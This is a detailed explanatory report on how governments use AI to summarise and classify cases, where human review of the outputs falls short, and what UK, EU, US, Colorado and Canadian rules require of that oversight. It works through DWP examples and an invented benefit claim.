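# Human oversight of AI in government: what ethics frameworks require and where human review falls short

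## How governments use AI to summarise and sort information

Human oversight of AI in government means having officials check, correct or overrule the output of the AI systems that public bodies use. It usually takes the form of human review, in which a person examines an AI output and can change or reject it. Governments rely on it because these systems make mistakes, and people can lose a benefit payment or the right to stay in a country as a result.

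Many government AI tools either summarise long documents or classify documents, claims or people into set categories. Clerks did both jobs long before computers, but software can now do them on ordinary written language, in seconds and in bulk.

### Summarising a document

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. To get a summary, an official gives the model a document and an instruction such as "summarise this in 200 words". The model writes the summary one word or fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment, given the instruction, the document and the summary so far, then picks one and adds it.

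No step in that procedure checks the result against the document. A good model mostly stays faithful to the document because training has made faithful wording far more probable, but the same process also produces its errors, which read just as smoothly. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (UK Government, 2025) warns departments that AI systems are "not guaranteed to be accurate" and tells them to watch for fluent but false output, usually called hallucinations.

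A reviewer of a summary has to look for:

- **Invented content**: the summary contains a statement with no basis in the source material.
- **Omission**: the summary leaves out something that matters to the decision.
- **Distortion**: the source material covers the point, but the summary changes its meaning, for instance by turning "may" into "will" or attaching a date to the wrong event.

Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch. Looking for the basis of each summary sentence in the original will expose inventions and most distortions, but a reviewer can find a missing fact only by reading the original in full, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

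### Sorting text into categories

A text classifier gives each piece of writing one or more labels from a predefined list. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs many of Britain's benefits, has published details of several classifiers. Its *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes a tool for a benefit that people claim when illness or disability limits their work. Claimants type their condition into a free text box, but the department needs a code from its own list of recognised conditions.

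The 2020 version of the tool matched conditions by spelling. It turned "Chronic Fatigue" into "Chronic Renal Failure" and got only 35% of conditions right. In 2024 DWP switched to a small language model that converts each phrase into 384 numbers, called an embedding. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tool converts the claimant's phrase, finds the closest entry on the department's list and returns that entry's code. It was right 87% of the time on a test of 360 real entries. DWP now reports a monthly average of 91.4%, or about one wrong code in twelve, but does not explain how it calculates that figure. In the same record, the department says it has not yet done a planned check on a sample of live matches because operational staff "seem to be content with the current accuracy".

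Another method treats each label as a claim about the text. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools that process about 25,000 scanned letters a day. For each letter, the model estimates the probability that a statement such as "this letter is about a change of address" follows from the contents. If the probability passes a set threshold, the letter gets the label. One tool looks for signs of vulnerability, such as suicide risk or domestic abuse, and the other sorts the remaining post into nine themes. DWP's development tests used at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. That is limited testing for a service of this size, though staff also checked its outputs by hand every day once it was running in a controlled live setting.

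A general-purpose LLM can also sort information by following written instructions. *Consult*, a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses an LLM this way to group public responses to consultations.

### Risk scores

Risk scoring is an older technique that does not need a language model. Developers run a statistical program on past cases with known outcomes to find which characteristics are associated with which outcomes. The program then estimates the probability of an outcome in a new case, and cases above a chosen threshold count as high risk.

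DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is the official record of such a system. An advance is money that a new claimant of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can borrow before the first regular payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and a DWP employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. The employee does not see the score or know that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases to guard against human bias. Much of the rest is secret. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) counted 17 redacted fields in the record and reported that staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million.

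Classifiers make two kinds of error. A **false positive** is a case that gets a label it should not have, such as an honest claimant flagged as a likely fraudster. A **false negative** is a case that does not get a label it should have. Lowering the threshold for "high risk" catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, and raising it does the reverse. When there are many labels, a single mistake can be both kinds of error. For example, filing "Chronic Fatigue" as renal failure is a false positive for renal failure and a false negative for fatigue. Developers usually report precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that the tool finds.

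Overall rates can hide large differences between groups. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the fraud model, shows that requests from non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as those from UK nationals. Flags for the two groups were correct about equally often, so requests from non-UK nationals were wrongly flagged a little over twice as often. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP concluded that the model should stay in use but needed retraining.

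These figures depend on the reviewers' decisions, because DWP counts a flag as correct when the employee refuses the advance. If the employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant whom the model flagged, that still counts as a success for the model. The department also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests to estimate how many the model should have flagged but did not.

### Informing an official and settling a case

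Public bodies usually say their AI informs people, who then decide. Australia's workplace regulator calls its systems "strictly advisory" in a statement in APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman*. A British minister told Parliament in July 2025 that decisions to pay or refuse a DWP claimant rest on human judgement, which AI does not replace, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025).

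The distinction matters because an output that settles a case takes effect even if it is wrong, while an official can still reject an output that only informs a decision. But the two kinds are harder to separate than such statements suggest. In the advances system, a person makes every refusal, but a request that neither the model nor any other fraud control flags goes through automatically. For most applicants, a low score therefore helps settle the case without an official looking at it. This does not harm the applicant, though it may cost the taxpayer money. Other outputs decide nothing and still change how an office treats someone. The campaign group Big Brother Watch describes council risk scores that determine how much evidence a benefit claimant must supply, from photocopies for low scores to home visits for high ones.

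In the United States, much regulation depends on this distinction. Federal agencies must apply extra safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which the White House budget office defines as a system whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) traced about a thousand systems across two years of official lists and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the stricter category. In more than half of those cases, the agency justified the change by saying that the output did not form the principal basis for a decision.

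Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, regards this as a loophole. One of her examples is a border surveillance tower that alerts agents when it detects a person. The Department of Homeland Security classes the tower as lower-impact because it only issues alerts. Froude argues that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. Her argument is strong for tools that select cases, since nobody examines what the tool passed over. It is weaker when an official has the complete file and time to read it.

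### Ethics frameworks and law

An ethics framework is official guidance on the responsible use of data and AI, usually without legal force of its own. The UK Government playbook, for example, sets out ten principles, with advice under each, for departments to apply alongside their own policies. Disregarding the playbook is not in itself illegal, but a department that does so may face awkward questions from ministers or auditors.

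Courts enforce statutes, so the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law bind a benefits office whether or not any AI guidance mentions them. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, is not itself law, but the regulator can investigate and fine bodies that breach the legislation the guidance explains. Procurement rules govern what a public body may buy and on what terms, and they apply before anyone uses an AI tool. A department can turn a principle into an enforceable duty by writing it into the supplier's contract.

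The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which DWP published the records described above, is a template for telling the public how a government tool works. It is compulsory for central departments, although no statute requires it. The minister Ian Murray explained in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) that the government enforces it through spending controls, under which a team must commit to publishing a record before it can get money for a tool within the standard's scope. The standard is weak when a department withholds information. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments take their grounds for redaction from the Freedom of Information Act, but the public cannot use the Act's routes to challenge those redactions.

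### An invented benefit claim

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Allen, 58, claims an illness benefit. On the form she writes "chronic fatigue, much worse since a virus in March". She attaches a six-page letter from her consultant, which says she can walk 200 metres on a good day but under 50 metres on most days. A classifier codes her claim as a short-term viral infection. An LLM summarises the letter and includes the sentence "The claimant can walk 200 metres." An official opens the file, sees the code and the summary at the top, and refuses the claim. The refusal letter gives her walking distance as the reason.

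A person could have checked at five points.

1. **When the documents arrive.** A clerk can make sure that all six pages scanned properly. If page four is missing, no later comparison with the file will reveal it.
2. **When the AI output appears.** Someone can compare the code with Ruth's own words, and the summary with the consultant's letter, before either goes on the file.
3. **When the official decides.** The letter is still there to open. By now, though, the official has already met a short and confident description of the case.
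4. **Before the decision letter goes out.** A colleague can test the stated reason against the source material. Testing it against the summary would only confirm the mistake.
5. **After Ruth reads the letter.** She knows how far she can walk, and she can appeal. This is an after-the-fact check: the refusal has already taken effect, and she can spot the error only because the letter happened to mention the distance.

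Real systems do not use all five points. DWP's condition-matching tool automatically registers the claim using the closest match. The agent checks the code later, as one of several tasks at the bottom of the screen. The second point is therefore missing, and errors it would have caught have to be caught at the third.

### How widely governments use these tools

The fullest official count of government AI uses is the US federal inventory, which the budget office released in April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The listed types include summarisation and text identification. Brookings puts the growth from the previous year at 69% and Global Government Forum puts it at 105%, because they use different totals for 2024. Agencies classed 445 of the uses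 as high-impact, and more than 85% of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards. At the Social Security Administration, just over half of the listed uses support service delivery and benefits processing.

The inventory is a rough guide. Agencies report their own AI use, and some are unsure what to include. According to FedScoop, the count leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. About 9% of the entries are retired systems.

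Britain has no equivalent total. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mechanism tallies every tool in operation. Britain does have a collection of transparency records, which stood at 125 in April 2026, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. A short list can still cover a lot of activity. DWP's condition matcher has handled more than 780,000 cases since 2020, and another of the department's tools checks two million messages a month from Universal Credit claimants for signs of a risk of harm, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). The Home Office planned to bring a tool for summarising asylum cases into live use in January 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026).

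Everyday summarising is probably the hardest use to count. The British standard covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", in the words of another of Murray's answers on Parallel Parliament, so a general office assistant that condenses a report for one official may well fall outside it. Such assistants are now common. UK departments give staff approved generative AI tools, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* records that Australia's social services department lists summarising documents among its staff's uses of AI and commits to having a person check every output before anyone acts on it.

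## What counts as human review

Human review means that a person examines an AI output and has the power to change or reject it. Someone who approves an output without examining it has not reviewed it, and neither has someone who examines it closely but must pass it on unchanged. Reviewing an output also differs from deciding a case, because an official can think hard about a claimant's circumstances without checking whether the AI summary of them is accurate.

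### Six conditions

To find and correct errors, a reviewer needs access to the source material, enough time, competence, independence from the AI output, authority to change it, and a chance to act before the decision takes effect. When one of these is missing, an error can go uncorrected, as in the invented case of Ruth Allen, where the AI summary included the 200 metres she can walk on a good day but left out her usual distance of under 50 metres.

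The official cannot find the error without access to the consultant's letter, because nothing in the summary gives them reason to doubt it. A right to request the letter may not be enough. Many officials will probably decide without it if it takes a day to arrive from another system.

Reading the six-page letter also takes nearly ten minutes, assuming 400 words a page and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. An official with three minutes per case can only skim it for something that matches the summary. The official finds "200 metres", which makes the mistaken summary seem correct.

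A competent reviewer understands both the subject and the tool. An official who does not know that the benefit depends on what a claimant can usually do might read both distances and see no problem. An official who thinks the software copies sentences out of the letter, and does not know that AI summaries tend to drop qualifications, will not look for phrases like "on a good day".

Independence means that the reviewer can form a view without being influenced by the output. An official who sees the summary first is likely to read the letter as support for it. Reading the letter first and noting a conclusion before opening the summary gives the official a better chance of noticing that the two conflict. Similarly, DWP employees who examine high-risk requests for Universal Credit advances do not see the model's score.

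If the official notices the error but has no authority to correct the summary or depart from it, Ruth still loses her claim. Even officials who have that authority may not use it if managers question every override and never question an approval, because staff learn that approving is safer.

Timing matters because a correction made a week after the refusal letter comes too late to keep Ruth from going a week without money. Even if the official's review is thorough, it has become an after-the-fact check.

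Meeting one condition more fully rarely makes up for the lack of another. For example, ten more minutes do not help an official who has no letter to read, and a medical expert with the full file can do nothing about a refusal that the software has already sent.

### In, on and over the loop

Officials and suppliers often describe oversight by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. In *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, Saxton (2026) says a person is in the loop if they approve each action, and on the loop if they can abort an action the system has started by itself. "Human over the loop" has a less settled meaning, but it usually refers to the people who decide whether to use a system, set its thresholds and withdraw it if it performs badly.

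DWP has examples of all three. An employee who must approve or decline a flagged advance is in the loop. An agent who can correct a medical code after the condition-matching tool has registered it is on the loop. The managers who kept the advances model in use but called for retraining were over the loop.

If the reviewer does nothing, the case waits when there is a human in the loop, but the output stands when there is a human on the loop. An overworked reviewer therefore causes delay in the first arrangement and lets errors through in the second, unless approving is so quick and easy that the first works much like the second.

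These labels don't show whether a reviewer has the letter, the time or the authority to disagree. Crick (2026) makes this point in *Human rights in the loop*, arguing that the useful questions are what the person can know and do, and what happens to them if they disagree with the system. Crick is chief scientific adviser at the department whose digital service publishes the government's AI playbook, but writes in a personal capacity.

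### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, a person's rights depend partly on whether a human took a real part in a decision about them. Parliament added the current rules, Articles 22A to 22D, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and they have applied since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A defines a decision as "significant" if it has a legal effect on someone or a similarly significant effect, such as refusing a benefit or a visa. It also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

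Article 22B restricts significant decisions that are made solely by automated means and use sensitive information, including health data. An organisation may make them only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or legal authority provides for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. An office would have to meet one of those conditions before letting software alone refuse illness benefits.

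When the law allows a solely automated decision, Article 22C lets the people affected get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers change part of the test by regulation. While the Act was a bill, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that ministers could use this power to waive restrictions where a person could not practicably influence a new technology.

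Human review therefore has two legal roles. If a human meaningfully reviews a case before the decision, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22C does not apply. If software decides alone, the affected person can ask for human review afterwards. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that such review before the decision removes the Article 22C safeguards even when AI strongly influenced the outcome. Ruth could still appeal under ordinary benefits law, but she could not rely on Article 22C if the official's part in her refusal counted as meaningful.

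This gives organisations a reason to describe their tools as mere support. They also avoid a duty to explain the logic of automated decisions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, identifies this duty as a possible barrier to full automation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) acknowledges that many organisations label their systems "decision support". Its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), takes this as a sign that people remain involved in many systems. It cites a survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they checked outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

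Those are organisations' accounts of their own habits. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, concluded that many employers were likely making solely automated decisions without realising it. A sample of 30 employers cannot show how common the problem is across the economy, still less in government, but it does show that an organisation can sincerely misjudge how much humans are involved in its decisions.

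The ICO's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what would count as meaningful. ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
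- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person before the organisation acts on it, and the organisation should record the reviewer's part in the decision. Designing the system does not count as human review, because designers finish long before any individual case arrives. Entering the data does not count either.

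The list covers most of the six conditions but has no separate item for time or for independence from the output. The ICO addressed part of that gap in 2019. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) records the regulator's statement that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also wanted reviewers to feel confident that they could override the system without being penalised.

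DWP's advances system fits the draft awkwardly. Employees do not know that a model sent them the request, which protects their independence but means they can hardly understand the model's limitations. Their involvement is probably still meaningful, because they examine the request itself and make any refusal themselves. The automatic approvals raise a harder problem. The ICO's examples of legal effects include approving access to a benefit as well as refusing it. On that wording, an advance approved because the model gave it a low score looks like a solely automated significant decision, even though the claimant has no reason to complain.

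The guidance is still a draft. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. On 13 November, the ICO still described its AI and automated decision-making guidance as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It also plans a statutory code of practice that will draw on the final text, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

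### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A woman who was refused a loan because of her score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency gave her only general information and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

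The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every application. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

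The ruling focuses on how far the outcome depends on the score, rather than on the person at the end of the process. A bank employee's signature on every refusal changes little if a low score nearly always leads to refusal. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so the ruling is easiest to apply to near-automatic refusals and much harder where officials follow a score most of the time.

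In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR still governs these decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it. The closest British equivalent is the requirement to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO says complex profiling makes it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge an outcome.

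The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, has pressed for a stricter approach in Britain. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, followed ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick). It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that was not simply shaped by the system's output.

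This adds the independence missing from the ICO's list. Reviewers can still consider the output, but they must have other grounds for their view. Crick adds an engineer's condition that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. However, the committee can only make recommendations. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

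### The duty to inquire

Public law also generally requires the person to whom Parliament gave a power to exercise it themselves, whether or not a decision is automated. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that a court might find unlawful delegation if a computer seems to have taken the decision. Officials who do make the decision themselves must also know enough to decide properly.

That second requirement takes its name from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, in the 1970s. As Huq recounts, the council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council reversed the plan. It then had to choose pupils for the grammar schools before term began, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary doubted that the council could finish in time and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

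The case reached the House of Lords, then the highest court. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

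Huq argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI. If an output materially influences a decision, the authority should look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far it must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* similarly says that a council may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where an AI tool's key inputs came from or how good they are.

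Under this duty, courts mostly let the authority choose its inquiries. They intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, so a claimant must show more than that further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because once officials rely heavily on a system, facts about its reliability become central to a rational decision.

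Huq's argument extends the old principle naturally, but it is a proposal from December 2026, not a ruling. Craig's worry also has some merit. DWP has tested its condition matcher on 360 real entries but has postponed a planned check of live matches because staff seem content. A further check would plainly be sensible, but a court might still find that a reasonable department could do without one, particularly since an agent can correct the code.

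The duty to inquire and the data protection test can lead to different results in the same case. If a department tested a summarising tool thoroughly but let officials approve refusals without reading them, the testing would help it under *Tameside*, but the approvals would fail the ICO's criteria. A department could also employ careful reviewers without knowing how often the tool goes wrong.

### Colorado's presumption

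A British organisation starts by assessing its own human involvement, whereas Colorado presumes that an AI output affected the decision once the person deciding has seen it. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). It covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as education and employment. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026.

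Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes how the rules work in hiring. If an employer reviews a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a candidate before or during a decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has decided against the tool's output also helps.

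In one example in the rules, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but a record of the review would probably rebut it. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the rebuttal fails.

The final wording is stricter than the first draft. Under one standard proposed in August in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), it mattered whether the decision-maker "saw the primary evidence, or only the ADMT output" (the automated technology's output). Under an alternative set out in Byte Back (2026), it mattered whether the person understood the subject and had authority to change the result. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions*, the presumption applied under both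 versions only if the output was also consistent with the final decision. In the adopted hiring example, seeing the score is enough.

In Britain, the Article 22C safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it. Colorado's law avoids this weakness by applying unless the organisation shows that the AI's output hardly mattered. When the law applies, a rejected candidate must get an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days and can ask for a human review, in which AI "may not assist".

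Disagreement with a tool is imperfect evidence of human review. Reviewers of an accurate tool should agree with it most of the time, so a low number of overrides could mean either a good tool or an inattentive reviewer. An employer could also produce a few overrides for show.

The rules have not yet been tested in practice. They are not final, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court order has suspended enforcement while xAI challenges it. The law covers people doing business in Colorado, so British departments can use it only as a model. That model has a large gap because the statute, as published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The classifier that coded Ruth's illness could therefore trigger a presumption of this kind, but the summary that made her lose the claim could not.

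### Four hard cases

If an official reads only the AI summary, thinks about it carefully and decides, a human has made the decision but has not reviewed the summary, because the official had nothing to compare it with. For an individual claim like Ruth's, this would probably also fall short of the ICO's draft, under which the reviewer should consider the relevant data behind the decision.

Human review means something different when the official is making policy. Ministers usually work from summaries and aren't expected to read 20,000 consultation responses. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, advises that officials need not read every response, but any AI summary they rely on must be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points. Someone therefore has to test the summarising tool against a good number of the original responses. This testing can support the official's reliance on the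 summary, and is close to what Huq's version of the duty to inquire would require.

An official who approves an output in seconds is harder to judge from the outside. A few seconds is enough to check that the tool returned the code for asthma when a claimant wrote "asthma", but far too little to review a six-page letter. Colorado's phrase "time reasonably necessary" handles this better than a fixed minimum would because it ties the time to the material. A department could compare how long each document takes to read with how long it stayed open on the reviewer's screen. A very short time would show that nobody read the letter, but a long time would prove little because the official may have left the screen.

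Checking a sample of a tool's outputs does not count as human review of the whole caseload. If staff examine 5 outputs in every 100, the other 95 people get no review, which is why the ICO's draft treats occasional spot-checks as insufficient. Managers can still use the sample to estimate how often the tool errs, and a department could rely on that evidence to show that it had made reasonable inquiries. Sampling also causes no legal problem if another official later examines every case properly before deciding it.

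The last official can object to an output but not change it. Alone, this official meets neither the definition nor the ICO's requirement that a reviewer have authority to alter the decision. If the objection goes into a log and the refusal letter still goes out, the official has had no effect on the decision. If the objection stops the letter until a manager who can change the result has looked at the file, the two of them can carry out a real review, provided the manager reads the consultant's letter and not just the objection.

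## What government ethics frameworks require

Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU all require some human oversight of AI in public bodies, but they differ on which uses need it and what the overseer has to do. Britain relies mostly on guidance. Canada, Australia and the United States have administrative rules that bind government agencies, and the EU has a statute.

### Britain's framework and playbook

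The UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, last updated on 18 December 2025, applies to any public sector project that uses data or AI. It has seven principles, such as transparency, fairness and safety, and treats human oversight as part of accountability. A team whose system includes automated processing should:

- record how much of the process software handles and how much people control;
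- name the people responsible for oversight and for managing risks;
- avoid fully automated decisions that could significantly affect individuals or groups, and make sure a person takes the final decision in these cases;
- make sure someone verifies the output of any LLM tool, looking for incorrect information and bias.

Whether a human needs to make the final decision depends on what is at stake for the people affected. LLM output needs to be verified because of the kind of tool that produced it, even when it is a summary that a policy team uses as background reading.

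The passage on oversight does not define verification or specify whether the checker must open the source material, whether a sample is enough, or whether the check must come before anyone relies on the output. An official who reads a summary and notices nothing odd could sincerely believe they had verified it. In the hypothetical case of Ruth Allen, an official made the final decision, in line with the framework, but still refused her claim because of a misleading summary. A department that wants staff to compare each summary with the original has to add that instruction itself.

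The framework makes an exception for chatbots because people could not normally review every reply an LLM gives. Teams should instead weigh the risk of wrong or harmful replies against the system's benefits. If the risk is high, it may be best not to use the system. In other cases, teams can reduce the risk, for instance by making it easy to reach a human agent when the chatbot fails.

That is reasonable for a chatbot, but checking is difficult partly because of the volume of outputs, and departments also want software to read their post because they receive so much of it. The concession does not specify the volume at which checking other outputs becomes impossible, or whether a department that reaches it may weigh risks instead of checking.

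Principle 4 of the UK Government playbook, published in February 2025, calls for "meaningful human control" at the right stages. It says people should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced, even if the software does not make the decision alone. This covers more decisions than the framework's rule on fully automated decisions. However, Principle 4 does not specify whether validating a decision means re-examining the evidence or just confirming that the result looks sensible.

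For tools that have to respond instantly, the playbook moves human control to other stages. Departments should test the tool fully before launch, check it regularly once it is live, and let users report problems and prompt a human review. User reports help most with errors that users can recognise, such as a wrong office address. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify for a benefit, they may believe it and never apply.

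Under the framework, a team should set up a human-in-the-loop process in risky or high-impact situations, run by people who can identify risks and intervene. It should keep records that show who made a decision and what evidence they used. When buying an LLM tool, it should consider asking the supplier how often the tool hallucinates and under what conditions. A good answer would let the department tell its reviewers how much made-up information to expect, but not how many omissions, such as the one that misled the official in Ruth's case.

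The framework relies on named people to enforce all this. Each project should have a senior responsible owner who is accountable for it. The public body remains responsible for every decision it makes with the help of an algorithm, even if a supplier built the algorithm.

### Canada's scoring system

Canada scores a system to decide how much human involvement it needs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and binds most federal departments. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees how the government manages itself.

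The directive applies to any system that helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this covers systems used at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include tools that classify a client, estimate the probability of fraud, or summarise a client's information so that an officer can determine eligibility. Canada's rules would therefore cover the summary of Ruth's letter, but Colorado's law on automated decisions would not. The directive would not cover a summary of a news article, a spam filter or a program that checks whether an applicant has filled in every box.

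Once a system is in scope, the department completes a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department has done to reduce the risk, worth up to 77. The department turns its risk score into a percentage of the maximum, which gives the impact level:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expected effects of the decision | Human involvement |
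|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | Specific points for human intervention, and a human final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Specific points for human intervention, and a human final decision |

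The right-hand column follows the directive's 2023 text. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal study, gives the same rule for the two highest levels in its account of current Canadian law.

A department that scores at least 80% on the questions about reducing risk can deduct 15% from the system's risk score. For example, a system with a risk score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, is at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the system's score falls to 80.75, or 48%, which moves it to Level II, where software may decide alone.

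The deduction makes this difference only for systems with risk scores from about 87 to 99. There is an argument for it, since a well-managed system is probably less dangerous. But the deduction depends on questions about consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and a department could do well on all of them without anyone comparing the output with the file.

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves and are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. On questions about risk, this can make a system look safer than it is. They must complete the assessment at the design stage and again before launch, and publish the final result, so outsiders can at least see what a department claimed.

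For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a tool that helps to prioritise claims. The tool scored 30 points, which put it at Level I, so the department needed no peer review, no notice to claimants and no direct human involvement in decisions. A low level makes sense for a tool that only orders a queue, although claimants at the back of the queue wait longer.

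The directive's training requirements also rise with the level. In the 2023 text, Level I requires no training and Level II requires only documentation on how the system works. Staff must complete courses at Level III and repeat them at Level IV, where the department must also have a way to verify that they did. A department's most senior official approves a Level III system, and the Treasury Board approves a Level IV system. From Level II upwards, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside experts to review the system before it goes live. These experts can find flaws in the system's design, but they do not look at individual cases, so they would not find a wrong summary of one person's letter.

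The 2023 text requires a person to make the final decision but not to check the output behind it. A draft set of amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have closed this gap. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them. At the lower levels, people would take part in quality assurance and could also override the system. Departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to find and correct problems. A department can use a record of overrides to see where its reviewers disagree with the tool, but not to find errors that everyone missed.

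The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes in general terms, as improvements to transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring.

The directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or national security systems. It also exempts systems that date from before April 2020, unless a department has significantly modified them. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a central review board for an exception. The directive covers pilots as soon as they contribute to decisions about real clients. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board can impose any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows.

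### Australia's two documents

Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed on the National Framework for the Assurance of Artificial Intelligence in Government in June 2024. It applies the country's eight AI ethics principles to public bodies and advises them to avoid relying too heavily on AI tools, because staff who do so may accept incorrect or biased outputs.

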